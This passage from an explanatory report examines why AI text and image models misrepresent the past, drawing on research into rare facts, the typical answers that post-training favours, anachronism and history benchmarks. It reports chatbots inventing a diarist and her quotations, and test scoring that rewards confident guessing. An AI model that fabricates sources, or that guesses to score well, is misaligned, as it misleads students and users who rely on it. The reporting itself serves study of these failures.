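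Captions and styles still have two weaknesses. People share pictures without their captions, as they did with the Gemini screenshots, and a convention works only if viewers can tell that somebody chose it. Nolan chose Nyong'o and explained the choice in interviews. But when a user types "a Greek queen" and a hidden rewriting step adds an ancestry, the user can't know whether the result is a reimagining, a claim about ancient Greece or an accident. A user who asks for a Black Helen knows it is a reimagining, but a stranger who later comes across a realistic picture with no label still can't tell.

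## Why AI models lose rare facts about the past

A model asked for "musicians at the court of Henry VIII" is unlikely to show John Blanke, the Black trumpeter at the Tudor court, unless the prompt names him. The training data may hardly mention him, and even a model that has stored the fact may not recall it when the prompt names only the court. A rare fact is also hard to tell from a plausible falsehood. Later stages of training and image generation then favour familiar answers, which often come from old or popular sources.

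### How often the training data mention a fact

Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, took sets of trivia questions and counted the training documents that mentioned the people or things in each question and its answer. Models answered correctly more often when there were more such documents. Larger models did better on rare facts, but the researchers estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions with few such documents.

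*Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) took a random sample of people, places, organisations, artworks and products from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and counted how often each appeared in the open training data of a model called OLMo. A few appeared very often, but most hardly appeared at all. People like Blanke are in this long tail of rarely mentioned names.

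Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, put the effects of rarity and model size into one formula. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than fifty, and checked almost 9,000 answers against library databases. For the 16 models in their main analysis, the quality of the references followed

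quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) in the model. S is the number of publications on the topic, a stand-in for how often the training data mention it. σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1 along an S-shaped curve, and α, β and γ are constants fitted to the results. Model size and topic frequency together explained 60 percent of the variation in scores.

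In the middle of the curve, a topic with a tenth as many publications scored about 0.08 lower. Among Meta's Llama models, one with ten times as many parameters scored about 0.22 higher. So moving to a topic a thousand times rarer lowered the score roughly as much as using a model a tenth of the size. Smith and colleagues suggest that a model has to store more facts than it has separate places for, so the facts overlap and interfere with one another. Repetition would then strengthen a fact, and extra capacity would reduce the interference. The results fit this explanation but don't prove it. References are a demanding test, because the title, authors and year must all be right.

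Models also do worse on facts about the distant past. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models about universities, museums, bridges and similar things, often about when they were founded. The average score was 0.40 for those founded between 1900 and 1950 but 0.25 for those from before 1800, which have fewer digital records. Fame helped models name a thing much more than it helped them date it, apparently because each fact needs enough mentions of its own in the training data. A model may therefore be able to describe Henry VIII's court at length but not to say what one of its trumpeters was paid.

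Rarity seems to lead at least some models to omit facts more than to invent them. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 gave 24 percent of the expected facts about the most obscure subjects and 39 percent about the best known. The share of its statements that were correct barely changed, at 76 and 79 percent. DeepSeek V3.2, however, was also less accurate about obscure subjects.

The largest models have stored many of the facts they leave out. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They tested storage by giving each model the original passage up to the fact and asking it to supply the rest. They tested recall by asking about the same fact in different wordings and in both directions. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not reliably recall 25 to 33 percent of them without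 reasoning first. Popular and obscure facts differed by only a few percentage points in storage, but often by more than 25 points in recall.

The direction of the question mattered too. A passage about the band Oasis says that it played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Models can more easily say where Oasis played its first gig than which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. This disadvantage disappeared when Calderon and colleagues offered a choice of answers, so the models had the information but could not easily recall it when the question was reversed.

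Requests for pictures of the past usually require a model to recall facts in the harder direction. An article about Blanke starts with him and then describes the court, whereas a user asks for a picture of the court without asking who was there. Calderon and colleagues did not test such requests, but their result suggests that a model could answer every question about Blanke and still leave him out of the picture. Their facts also came from Wikipedia, so their high figures for stored facts don't apply to a sailor whose name survives only in an unpublished muster roll.

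Extra training on rare subjects doesn't always help. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) trained small models further on documents with updated facts. The models briefly learned facts about frequently mentioned subjects and then lost them, but never learned some of the rare ones.

### Why a rare truth looks like a plausible falsehood

Suppose the training data contain ten statements about the home towns of naval surgeons. Five are about one surgeon, three are about another, and two more surgeons get one statement each. So two of the ten statements, or 20 percent, are the only ones about their surgeon. The mathematician Alan Turing worked out that this share estimates the chance that the next statement from the same source will be about someone new. If users ask about surgeons as often as writers mention them, about 20 percent of their questions will therefore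 be about men who are not in the training data. A model that answers those questions anyway will nearly always be wrong, because no rule connects a surgeon to his town and there are hundreds of towns.

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, turned this reasoning into a lower limit on how often a model makes false statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended it to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99 percent,

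error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the share of training statements whose subject appears in no other statement, E is the number of possible wrong answers to each question, and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true frequencies, and ordinary training keeps it small. For example, a model might train on 100 million statements about birthdays, 20 percent of which are about people mentioned only once. Each person has 364 possible wrong birthdays, so if δ is zero, the limit is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 percent.

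The proof compares a model's errors when it writes with its errors when it uses its probabilities to sort statements, half of them true and half random errors. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate in writing is at least about twice the error rate in sorting, apart from small corrections. Misspellings are easy to sort out because they break patterns that millions of other words follow. But "John Blanke earned eight pence a day" and "John Blanke earned seven pence a day" follow the same pattern. Unless the model has learned his wage, it has no basis for rating the true sentence as more likely.

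A developer can make a model more cautious by setting a stricter standard of plausibility, but this removes both sentences, and relaxing the standard admits both. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by others showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid statements or miss some valid ones. Pictures of the past can likewise show things that are false or leave out things that are true.

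The limit applies only to base models, which have finished training on ordinary text but not the later stages that make them into chatbots, and only when there are many possible wrong answers. If a detail has only two options, E is 1, so the formula subtracts 2 and predicts nothing. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the 2023 version also predicts nothing once the training data are large enough compared with the number of unseen statements. The result is therefore most useful for names, dates and wages. It explains much less about the sex or skin colour of people in a crowd, where a model has strong patterns to follow.

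Kalai and colleagues also explain why chatbots keep guessing after the later stages of training. Nine of the ten widely used tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so guessing could only raise a chatbot's score. They suggest that test instructions state a penalty for wrong answers. If chatbots should answer only when they are more than 90 percent confident, the test would give one point for each correct answer and take away nine for each mistake. A chatbot trained this way could decline to give Blanke's date of birth, but a picture of him would still have to show him at some age.

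### How later training and guidance favour the typical

Developers adjust a base model in post-training, partly by rewarding the kinds of answers that people rate highly. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argued that raters prefer familiar text. From a public collection of ratings, they took 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. Raters still tended to call an answer more helpful if a base model assigned it a higher probability. The weight of this preference, α, was 0.57 or 0.65 depending on the base model, where zero would mean no preference.

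If several answers are otherwise equally good, this preference changes their probabilities in a predictable way. An answer with probability p in the base model ends up with a share proportional to

p^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

β is a setting that limits how far post-training can move the model from where it started. Because α is positive, γ is greater than 1, and common answers gain at the expense of rare ones. Suppose a base model describes a royal trumpeter of 1509 as Black one time in nine, as in the real list, and otherwise as white. If γ is 2, the odds change from 1 to 8 to 1 to 64, and a Black trumpeter appears about 1.5 percent of the time. If γ is 3, he appears 0.2 percent of the time. The model has not lost the fact, but few users would ever see it.

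Image generators have a similar step, called guidance. While removing noise from a picture, the software makes one estimate with the prompt and another without it, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture matches the prompt more clearly. In idealised form, the chance of getting an image becomes proportional to

P(image) × P(prompt | image)^w

where w is the strength of the guidance. At w = 1 there is no exaggeration, and engineers commonly set it much higher. Suppose a picture of a white man with a trumpet in Tudor dress fits the caption "Tudor royal trumpeter" with a probability of 0.9, and one of a Black man with a probability of 0.6, because few training captions paired the two. Raising w from 1 to 7 would cut the Black trumpeter's share from one in nine to about 1 percent. The effect reverses if the prompt mentions a Black trumpeter, since guidance then favours pictures that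 clearly show one.

Zhang and colleagues proposed a simple remedy for text, which is to ask for several answers at once with the probability of each. A chatbot they asked five times for a joke about coffee told the same one each time, but it gave five different jokes when they used this method. Even a model that favors the most typical answer will vary its jokes in a list, because a typical list contains different jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, across ten models, the method raised a measure of diversity from 22 to 35 out of 100 for stories and from 11 to 22 for poems. Human judges saw a smaller change in the stories, from 2.74 to 3.06 on a scale of 1 to 4.

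Later work suggests that the probabilities add little. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did no better than asking for a full list of answers. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) found that when models had to choose evenly among several options, more than 94 percent of the calls returned the same one. In some cases the model favoured one option by more than a million to one, so no available randomness setting could correct it. A chatbot might therefore state correctly that one of the nine trumpeters was Black and still describe a white man almost every time.

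The problem persists in recent models. *PRISM* (2026) still describes their output as concentrated on a small set of familiar answers. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) tested models that handle both text and images and found that nearly all of them settled on one choice in several tasks involving social identity.

Training on generated material could make the loss permanent. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) reports small simulations in which each generation of a model learned from selected outputs of the one before. When the new data replaced the old, the smallest group disappeared in samples of 100 and 300 and almost disappeared in samples of 500. When the old data was kept, the group shrank but survived. Real training sets are far more complicated, but these results suggest that the original documents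 should stay in them.

### The Neanderthals of the 1960s

A model learns what is typical from its sources, which may be out of date. Magnani and Clindaniel (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Interpretation of the Past*, tested this with Neanderthals. Scholars once pictured Neanderthals as stooping brutes but now credit them with complex tools and perhaps fitted clothing. The researchers generated 400 images with DALL·E 3 and 200 short texts with GPT-3.5, all about a day in a Neanderthal's life. Half of the prompts asked for expert knowledge. For half of the images, they also told the system not to rewrite the prompt.

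Magnani and Clindaniel then compared the outputs with 2,063 abstracts of scholarly publications from 1923 to 2023. A program called CLIP converted every image and text into a list of numbers, so that items with similar content had similar numbers. For each set of outputs, they found the 20 years whose abstracts were closest and averaged those years. The texts were closest to scholarship from the early 1960s, the rewritten prompts to scholarship from the early 1970s, and the images to scholarship from the late 1980s and early 1990s. With the plain request, prompt rewriting moved the images' average year about two years earlier.

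These dates are less precise than they look. The 20 closest years came from about 80 with abstracts, so outputs that resembled no particular period would also average out near the middle of the range. The image result could therefore reflect outdated knowledge or no clear match with any period. The texts also differed from the abstracts in genre, since scholars rarely describe everyday scenes such as a meal in a cave.

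The AI images of Neanderthals showed hairy, slightly stooped figures with features too ape-like for any known Neanderthal, beside baskets, thatched roofs, ladders, glass and metal. Muscular men dominated the most representative images, and only one of these included a child. Yet women and children must have made up more than half of most Neanderthal groups. Models can therefore leave out most of a group if their sources did.

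Magnani and Clindaniel suspect that copyright is part of the cause. They could download only 378 full articles, most of them from 1927 or earlier, because older work is free to use and much recent work is behind paywalls. If the AI companies' training data have the same gap, their models will have learned more from old scholarship than from new. This explanation is plausible, but the companies have not said what data they used.

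The systems in the study are also old. The blog post *AI Is Good But Far From Perfect* (Rubicondior, 2026) describes an informal test of a newer one, ChatGPT 5.2. The chatbot correctly criticised one of the study's images for its metal-looking tools and missing children, then produced a "scientifically accurate" picture with shiny spear points and no women or children. Further attempts repeated the metal points. One user's trial can't show how common this is, but it shows that a system can identify a mistake in one image and still repeat it in another.

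### A diary that was never online

Popular sources can displace rare ones in text as well. In *AI Is an Anti-Primary Source Machine*, Georgetown University historian Jordan Sand (2026) describes a test with a document that no chatbot could have found. He teaches a paragraph from the diary of Setsuko S., a sixteen-year-old Japanese schoolgirl in 1944. Her family printed the diary privately in 2019, and Sand translated the passage himself. Setsuko had been evacuated to the countryside and read in a newspaper about civilians who killed themselves during the Battle of Saipan. She hoped to become "no weaker" than the women who died there.

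Sand asked three chatbots what the diarist had written about Saipan. Gemini Pro wrongly described her as a typist who lived on the island, and gave her diary an opening line that a web search traced to a Japanese soldier. It also said she had lost faith in the war, but the real entry is fervently patriotic. ChatGPT gave several lines of false quotation. DeepSeek correctly answered that it knew of no verifiable sources about such a diary.

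The chatbots made up the diaries and set them during the battle of Saipan, although the question mentioned only a diary and an island. They did so because most English texts that connect Japan with Saipan are about the battle. Sand calls this a "lowest common denominator problem", in which the most popular sources outweigh all the others. The invented diarist feels what a modern reader would expect her to feel, and a student who relied on her would never learn about the girl who admired the suicides.

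Sand concludes that making things up is fundamental to how chatbots work. DeepSeek's answer counts against this, as does Kalai and colleagues' argument that training can teach a model to decline to answer. But three answers to one question can't show which chatbot is more reliable.

### Writing as if it were 1884

AI stories can also contain language and beliefs that don't fit their period. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. A smaller model trained to estimate when prose was written dated most of the continuations to the twenty-first century. Giving GPT-4o twenty examples helped no more than giving it one.

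Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small set of examples, worked much better. After a smaller version of GPT-4o was trained on about 2,000 passages, the dating program could hardly distinguish its prose from authentic writing. Expert readers did better in a second test. Asked to pick the one authentic passage from a set that also included three generated ones, they chose correctly 56 percent of the time and picked the fine-tuned model's passage 30 percent of the time.

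Some of the hardest passages were difficult because their original writers were wrong. In the early twentieth century, writers often explained beriberi, a disease caused by lack of vitamin B1, as a fungal infection. A 1913 book described a richly coloured sunrise on the moon, because nobody had seen a photograph of a world without air. A chatbot that gets these facts right when writing as someone from the period introduces an anachronism. Up to a fifth of the outputs contained more obvious anachronisms, such as a remark that something was "not yet known" in 1914.

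One way to avoid such errors is to train a model only on old texts. Underwood and colleagues tested GPT-1914, a small model trained on books from 1880 to 1914 for about $1,440. It reproduced the style of the period, but its arguments were often incoherent. A larger model of this kind, Talkie-1930, appeared in 2026.

Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, compared it with commercial models on 866 questions about the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. They took the answers from 187 books, diaries, newspapers and other texts of the time. Each question specified a point of view. One asked for the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu's view, in 1922, of how central the British politician Thomas Macaulay had been to Western education in India. Basu held that Indians had begun this education themselves, long before Macaulay wrote about it. A British commission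 of 1882 had given Macaulay the decisive role, so a chatbot with only one "historical" view would get either Basu's or the commission's position wrong.

| Model | Knowledge and inference | Writing in context | Average error in apparent date | Likeness to authentic prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 26 | 79 years too late | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 69 | 44 | 28 years too late | 12 |
| GPT-4.1, fine-tuned | 63 | 54 | 3 years too late | 88 |
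| GPT-5.6 | 92 | 72 | 7 years too late | 29 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 71 | 4 years too late | 24 |
| Talkie-1930, conversational version | 23 | 33 | 13 years too late | 32 |

The columns without years are scores out of 100, though an authentic passage would average only about 90 for writing in context. Commercial models had improved greatly in two years, and GPT-6 Astra could match a given decade almost perfectly. Its prose was still easy to tell from authentic writing because it exaggerated what now seems old-fashioned about the period. Characters said "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have, and women became implausibly pious. The Neanderthals' excessive body hair was a similar exaggeration of a feature that people now associate with the past.

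Talkie-1930 did better when Underwood and colleagues measured the probability each model assigned to authentic answers. On passages written for a particular context, it preferred the authentic answer 25 percent of the time, against 14 percent for a model of the same size trained on the modern web. But its training data contains nothing written after 1930, and it mixes up periods within that data. A text from 1925 is as anachronistic in a story set in 1840 as one from 2025 would be in a story set in 1940. The data is also limited to what people wrote down and publishers mostly chose to print, so the model would reproduce the period's omissions along with its style.

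### What history tests have measured

The best-known test of historical knowledge for language models is HiST-LLM, which uses data from Seshat, a databank on past societies. It has 36,000 data points on more than 600 societies from the Neolithic to the Industrial Revolution, according to *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026). Models must identify whether a society had a given feature, and whether scholars have direct evidence for the answer or have only inferred it. GPT-4 Turbo, the best model when the test appeared in 2024, scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing.

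That score is too old to describe current models, but there seem to be no published HiST-LLM results for 2026 models. *Reasoning4Sciences* noted in June that nobody had systematically tested reasoning models on history. *Chronologic* has since partly filled that gap. Its knowledge questions come largely from textbooks and reference works of the period, so GPT-6 Astra's score of 96 shows command of what educated people commonly knew then.

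Research questions remain harder. *Can LLMs Act as Historians?* (2026) tested 18 models on 400 questions about the Chinese imperial examinations, which lasted more than 1,300 years, and graded the answers against 10,891 detailed criteria. Even the best models struggled with the complex questions. Neither result is strong evidence of how well models know rare people. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) warns that common ways of testing hide failures on rare facts. If one question in fifty concerned someone like Blanke, a model could miss all of those questions and still score 98 percent.

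### What search and reasoning can repair

Search helps most with facts a model never learned. Kandpal and colleagues found that retrieval, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, made answers depend less on how often the training data mentioned a fact. Reasoning helps with facts the model has stored but can't recall. In tests by Calderon and colleagues, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 percent of these facts, with the largest gains on obscure facts and reversed questions. If those figures hold for GPT-5 and Gemini 3, about 9 to 20 percent of the facts would still be stored but not recalled.

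Both remedies work only if the system has a reason to look for the rare person. A search for "Black people at the Tudor court" leads to Blanke, but a search for "Tudor musicians" may return pages about lutes. To include people like him, a system would have to check who else was there before writing the image prompt.

Search can also distinguish a rare truth from a plausible falsehood. For example, a page that quotes the wage book settles whether Blanke earned seven or eight pence. Search fails when the document isn't online, and then the only accurate answer is the one DeepSeek gave about the diary.

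Neither search nor reasoning stops a model from favoring the typical case. A chatbot that has just read that one trumpeter in nine was Black may still choose a white one every time. Ordinary software could instead pick at random, in proportion to the historical share, and state explicitly in the image model's prompt whom to show. This works only if the share is accurate, and historians seldom have a list as complete as the one for Henry VII's funeral.

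Search is a good remedy for outdated sources where recent scholarship is free to read. Reasoning may also help, because models often judge writing better than they produce it. When Underwood and colleagues showed reasoning models their own poor answers beside authentic ones, the models chose the authentic one 71 to 84 percent of the time. But a chatbot writing a story has no authentic passage to compare with its draft, and ChatGPT 5.2 kept drawing metal spears after explaining what was wrong with them.

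## How accuracy about the past is measured

A history test for a chatbot comes with an answer key, but checking a picture requires identifying who is in it and finding a record of who was really there. Researchers use software for much of both tasks because checking thousands of images by hand takes too long. Two benchmarks, or standard tests for comparing systems, deal directly with people in the past. DoFaiR covers named events, and HistVis covers everyday activities.

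### DoFaiR, step by step

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, built DoFaiR to find out what diversity instructions do to pictures of real events. It has 756 entries, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each pairs an event with a role in it, such as the local population at the founding of the People's Republic of China. The procedure runs as follows:

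1. GPT-4o lists famous events for a given period between 1700 and 2024, a given continent and a given majority group. It also suggests three roles for each event.
2. Software turns each entry into search questions, such as whether any Black people had that role, and collects passages from Wikipedia.
3. GPT-4o reads the passages and labels the dominant groups and all the groups involved. It has to cite evidence, and the researchers delete answers without any.
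4. An image model receives a request for the faces of "the representative people" in that role.
5. FairFace, a program that classifies faces, assigns each face in the picture to one of seven races and two genders.
6. Another program compares the result with the labels.

For race, the two main scores both count how many of the seven groups the picture gets right:

accuracy = groups on which picture and label agree / 7

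Dominant-group accuracy compares the most common group in the picture with the dominant group in the label. Involved-group accuracy compares all the groups in the picture with all those in the label. The F1 score penalizes both missing groups and false ones. A fourth measure subtracts the number of groups in the label from the number in the picture.

Among US senators in the 1870s, for example, the dominant group was white, and the groups involved were white and Black, because two senators, Hiram Revels and Blanche Bruce, were Black. A picture of five white senators gets 7 out of 7 for the dominant group but only 6 out of 7 for the groups involved. If one of the five is Black, it gets 7 out of 7 on both. Dominant-group accuracy measures whether a picture shows what was typical, and involved-group accuracy measures whether it shows every group that was present, including rare ones.

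Neither score depends on how many people of each group a picture shows. A picture of four white senators and three Black ones gets full marks on both, although the Senate never had more than one Black member at a time in that decade. Involved-group accuracy also applies to each picture separately, so a picture of five white senators loses marks even though almost any five senators of the time were white. The request for "representative" people makes this worse, since many readers would take the word to mean typical people.

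Wan and colleagues tested two image models, Stable Diffusion 2 and DALL·E 3, with and without a diversity instruction. One instruction asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the other added the condition that anyone could have the role irrespective of skin colour or race. These are the results for DALL·E 3 on race:

| Request | Dominant-group accuracy | Involved-group accuracy | Groups shown beyond those in the label |
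|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 77.4% | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| "Diverse racial groups" | 72.3% | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 78.2% | 68.6% | 1.0 |
| "Irrespective of" race | 72.2% | 56.4% | 2.2 |
| The same, with retrieved facts | 81.1% | 69.5% | 1.0 |

Both instructions reduced both kinds of accuracy. The effect on Stable Diffusion was smaller: its involved-group accuracy fell from 63.7 percent to 60.8 or 58.6 percent, depending on the instruction. Even with the plain request, DALL·E 3's pictures showed on average more than one group too many. One possible reason is that OpenAI's software was already rewriting prompts, so some diversity wording may have reached the model.

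The scores are inflated because most of the seven groups were absent from most events, and a picture gets credit for every group it correctly leaves out. The effect can be calculated from the label counts that Wan and colleagues published for each group. A system that drew only white people for every event would score about 81 percent for the dominant group and 72 percent for the groups involved. The second figure is higher than any that DALL·E 3 achieved. A system that drew only the dominant groups would score about 86 percent on involved-group accuracy, even though that measure is meant to detect missing minorities.

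The fall in accuracy is still real, since the F-1 score, which gives less credit for easy absences, also fell from 60 to about 52 with the instructions. It rose to about 63 with retrieved facts. But the accuracy percentages don't reliably measure how well a system shows rare people, because a developer trying to maximise involved-group accuracy could score very well by leaving them out.

### Adding facts to the prompt

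The retrieved facts in the table come from a method called fact-augmented intervention. Before the image model receives the request, a language model writes a note on the race or gender of the people who took part, and software adds the note to the prompt. The language model writes the note from memory in one version of the method and reads passages from Wikipedia first in the other.

Memory helped less than Wikipedia did. It raised involved-group accuracy on race to 66.1 percent with the first diversity instruction and 60.9 percent with the second. Wan and colleagues also tried telling the language model to think step by step, which nearly restored the original accuracy on race but did little for gender. In some cases the model correctly inferred that only men had taken part, then planned to add women because the instruction asked for diversity. A system can therefore infer the facts correctly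 and still produce an inaccurate picture if its instructions don't specify whether accuracy or diversity takes priority.

The success of the Wikipedia version is less impressive than it looks because its passages came from the same kind of search, on the same website, as the passages used to make the labels. The experiment shows that an image model can follow demographic facts when a prompt includes them, but it can't show how often the method would find the right facts about an event that Wikipedia covers badly.

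The same limit affects the labels, because a group counts as involved only if GPT-4o found evidence of it in the passages. If a few Black sailors took part in an expedition and no passage mentions them, the benchmark treats a picture that includes one as wrong. People who may have been present but went unrecorded therefore count as errors, and so do documented people whose records nobody has summarised on Wikipedia. Two student volunteers familiar with research on language models checked 100 of the race entries and judged 93 percent of the involved-group labels correct. However, checking whether a rare group is missing from a label takes a historian's knowledge of the event.

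### HistVis

*Synthetic History* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić, 2025) studies AI pictures of ordinary life instead of famous events. The prompts all have the form "a person [activity] in the [time period]", with 100 activities such as cooking dinner, praying and ploughing a field. The ten periods are the five centuries from the seventeenth to the twenty-first and five decades of the twentieth. Three freely available models, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 Schnell, each made ten pictures for every combination of activity and period, 30,000 in all.

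The first finding was that the models gave each century its own visual style, even though the prompts had not asked for one. A classifier trained on labelled artworks classified 93 percent of Stable Diffusion XL's seventeenth-century pictures as engravings. The other two models mostly produced paintings for that century. For the 1910s, between 73 and 82 percent of each model's pictures were black and white. When the researchers asked Stable Diffusion XL for photorealistic pictures and told it to avoid black and white, 83 percent of the seventeenth-century ones still looked like engravings. Users who want a lifelike picture of a seventeenth-century kitchen may therefore have trouble getting one, although an engraving is not a factual error.

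To find anachronisms, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić had GPT-4o read each prompt and list things that should not be in the picture, with a yes-or-no question about each. For a person listening to music in the eighteenth century, one question was whether the person was using headphones or a smartphone. Three models that can interpret images then answered the questions, and the majority answer was used. This method found headphones in images of the eighteenth century, a laptop in the 1930s and a smartphone in the 1950s.

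Stable Diffusion 3 produced anachronisms most often. About 15 percent of its pictures of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries contained one, as did a quarter of its pictures of the 1930s. The figure for FLUX.1 was 12 to 13 percent for each century before the present one, and Stable Diffusion XL stayed below 5 percent in most periods. The activity often seems to have mattered more than the date. In every picture of seventeenth-century ironing, Stable Diffusion 3 drew modern equipment. A few prompts made anachronisms likely, for example by asking for a person "communicating using a device".

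Crowd workers checked 1,800 of the pictures, and the three-model vote matched their majority judgment 75 percent of the time. How good that result is depends on how often the workers found an anachronism. If they found one in 20 percent of the pictures, a program that always answered "no anachronism" would have matched them 80 percent of the time. The workers were also not historians, so although they could spot a smartphone, many of them would probably miss a coat that was forty years too late.

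### A person cooking, but where?

HistVis measures demographic accuracy by using FairFace to classify the people in the pictures and GPT-4o to estimate the plausible share of each sex and race for each activity and period. A group's score is the difference between its share in the pictures and GPT-4o's estimate. By this measure, FLUX.1 showed too many men, even in pictures of cooking. Stable Diffusion XL's pictures of the seventeenth century contained 930 men and 70 women. All three models showed mostly white people in the earlier centuries, and white people were generally overrepresented compared with GPT-4o's estimates.

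The result about women is convincing, because women were about half the population almost everywhere and did much of the work on the list. The result about race is much harder to interpret, because the prompts name no place, which raises the reference class problem again. The researchers told GPT-4o to consider the whole world and not focus on any one region. Europe had roughly a fifth of the world's people around 1700, so by a worldwide standard most pictures of a person cooking should show someone who isn't white. If the user had a Dutch village in mind, nearly all of them should show a white person.

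A world average also doesn't describe any actual scene. If one person in seven worldwide was African, that doesn't mean one cook in seven was African in every kitchen. In a set of pictures that followed the average properly, each picture would show the people and objects of one place, and the places would vary. But a system could get the same score by mixing people from every continent in one kitchen, even if no such kitchen existed.

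GPT-4o's estimates were also hard to check. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić compared them with historical statistics for education, agriculture and work, and found an average error of 4.6 percentage points. But the statistics covered sex and continent, not race, and began only in the nineteenth century. For that century, the estimates of Europe's share were off by 17 points. Nobody has checked the estimates for the two earlier centuries. The researchers present the estimates as a rough reference point for finding extreme cases, which is a fair use, but the estimates shouldn't be used to judge whether a particular picture is plausible.

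### Modern categories and machine judges

Both benchmarks use FairFace's seven races: white, Black, Indian, East Asian, Southeast Asian, Middle Eastern and Latino. These categories fit some historical populations badly. "Latino" covers people whose ancestors came from Europe, Africa, the Americas or all three. FairFace has no category for Native Americans or Aboriginal Australians, although half of DoFaiR's entries on race concern Australia and the Americas. An Aboriginal man at an event in colonial Sydney has to be classed as Black or put in another category that doesn't fit him, unless GPT-4o finds no suitable category and the entry is dropped.

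FairFace also makes mistakes, and these matter most for rare groups. When De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić ran a second classifier on 5,000 of their images, the two programs gave different races in 9 percent of cases. At least one must be wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 4.6 percent. If a program misclassifies one face in twenty, a picture of ten people has a 40 percent chance of containing at least one misclassified face, and one such error can add a group that the model never drew. Some of the extra groups that DoFaiR found in DALL·E 3's pictures may be such errors.

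Old artistic styles could make the errors worse. FairFace was trained on modern photographs, but most of Stable Diffusion XL's seventeenth-century pictures look like engravings, in which unshaded skin is the colour of the paper. FairFace may have classified some of the people in these pictures as white for that reason.

Using a language model to judge plausibility is riskier still. The model tends to leave out kinds of people who were rare, so a picture that also leaves them out will match its estimate. The score then measures agreement between two systems that may have learned from the same books and websites.

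For objects there is direct evidence of how well models judge. Park, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *AnachroBench*, took 1,600 photographs from between 1870 and 1929 and used software to insert something modern into each, such as a golf cart or a helicopter. They asked models whether the object was there and, separately, whether the scene fitted its stated country and period. Many models saw the object and accepted the scene anyway. The three image-reading models that HistVis relied on were among those tested:

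| Judge | Scenes rejected after the judge had noticed the modern object |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B (used in HistVis) | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B (used in HistVis) | 35% |
| GPT-4o (used in HistVis) | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91% |
| People | 89% |

HistVis avoids much of this weakness, because a question like "Is the person using headphones?" requires the model only to detect headphones. The weakness matters more for vaguer questions, such as whether someone's clothes are typical of the nineteenth century, and the three models disagreed about clothes, among other things. GPT-4o seems to have more trouble connecting facts than recognizing objects. On 84 especially hard pairs of photographs, its score rose from 11 to 93 percent when Park and colleagues added the date when each object was invented or came into wide use. Llama's score didn't change. Supplying dates could therefore improve a strong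 model's judgements in a benchmark, but only for objects whose dates are easy to look up.

Models may also rate pictures too generously. In Ströbel, Guo and colleagues' *Bringing Rome to Life* (2024), 21 history students and several models assessed DALL·E 3's pictures of ancient Rome. On a scale of 1 to 5, the students gave pictures of triumphal processions an average of 3.5, while GPT-4o gave them 4.1. When asked which of two pictures suited a prompt better, GPT-4o agreed with the students 57 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. Because of a mistake in the set-up, few students saw the same pictures, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed with each other.

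Experts can judge accuracy instead. In *Architecture inside the mirage* (2026), two architectural historians scored 600 images from five platforms. Expert scoring is slower and more expensive, but historians can explain why a detail is wrong and recognise when a rare detail is right.

### Tests of newer systems

All the image models in DoFaiR and HistVis are out of date. *GenExam* (2025), which sets drawing tasks from school and university subjects, shows how quickly image models have improved. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 1.15 out of 2 for the logical consistency of its history drawings, its successor GPT-Image-1.5 scored 1.76, and Google's Nano Banana Pro scored the full 2. However, these tasks test whether a drawing is correct, not which people a system shows when the user doesn't specify.

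Some newer benchmarks give higher scores to pictures that show what was typical of a period. *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 systems, and GPT Image 2 came first with about 65 points out of 100. One criterion is whether a picture includes the iconic elements of its period. The 80 people whose ratings trained the automatic judge came from art academies, so they were better qualified to assess composition than historical detail.

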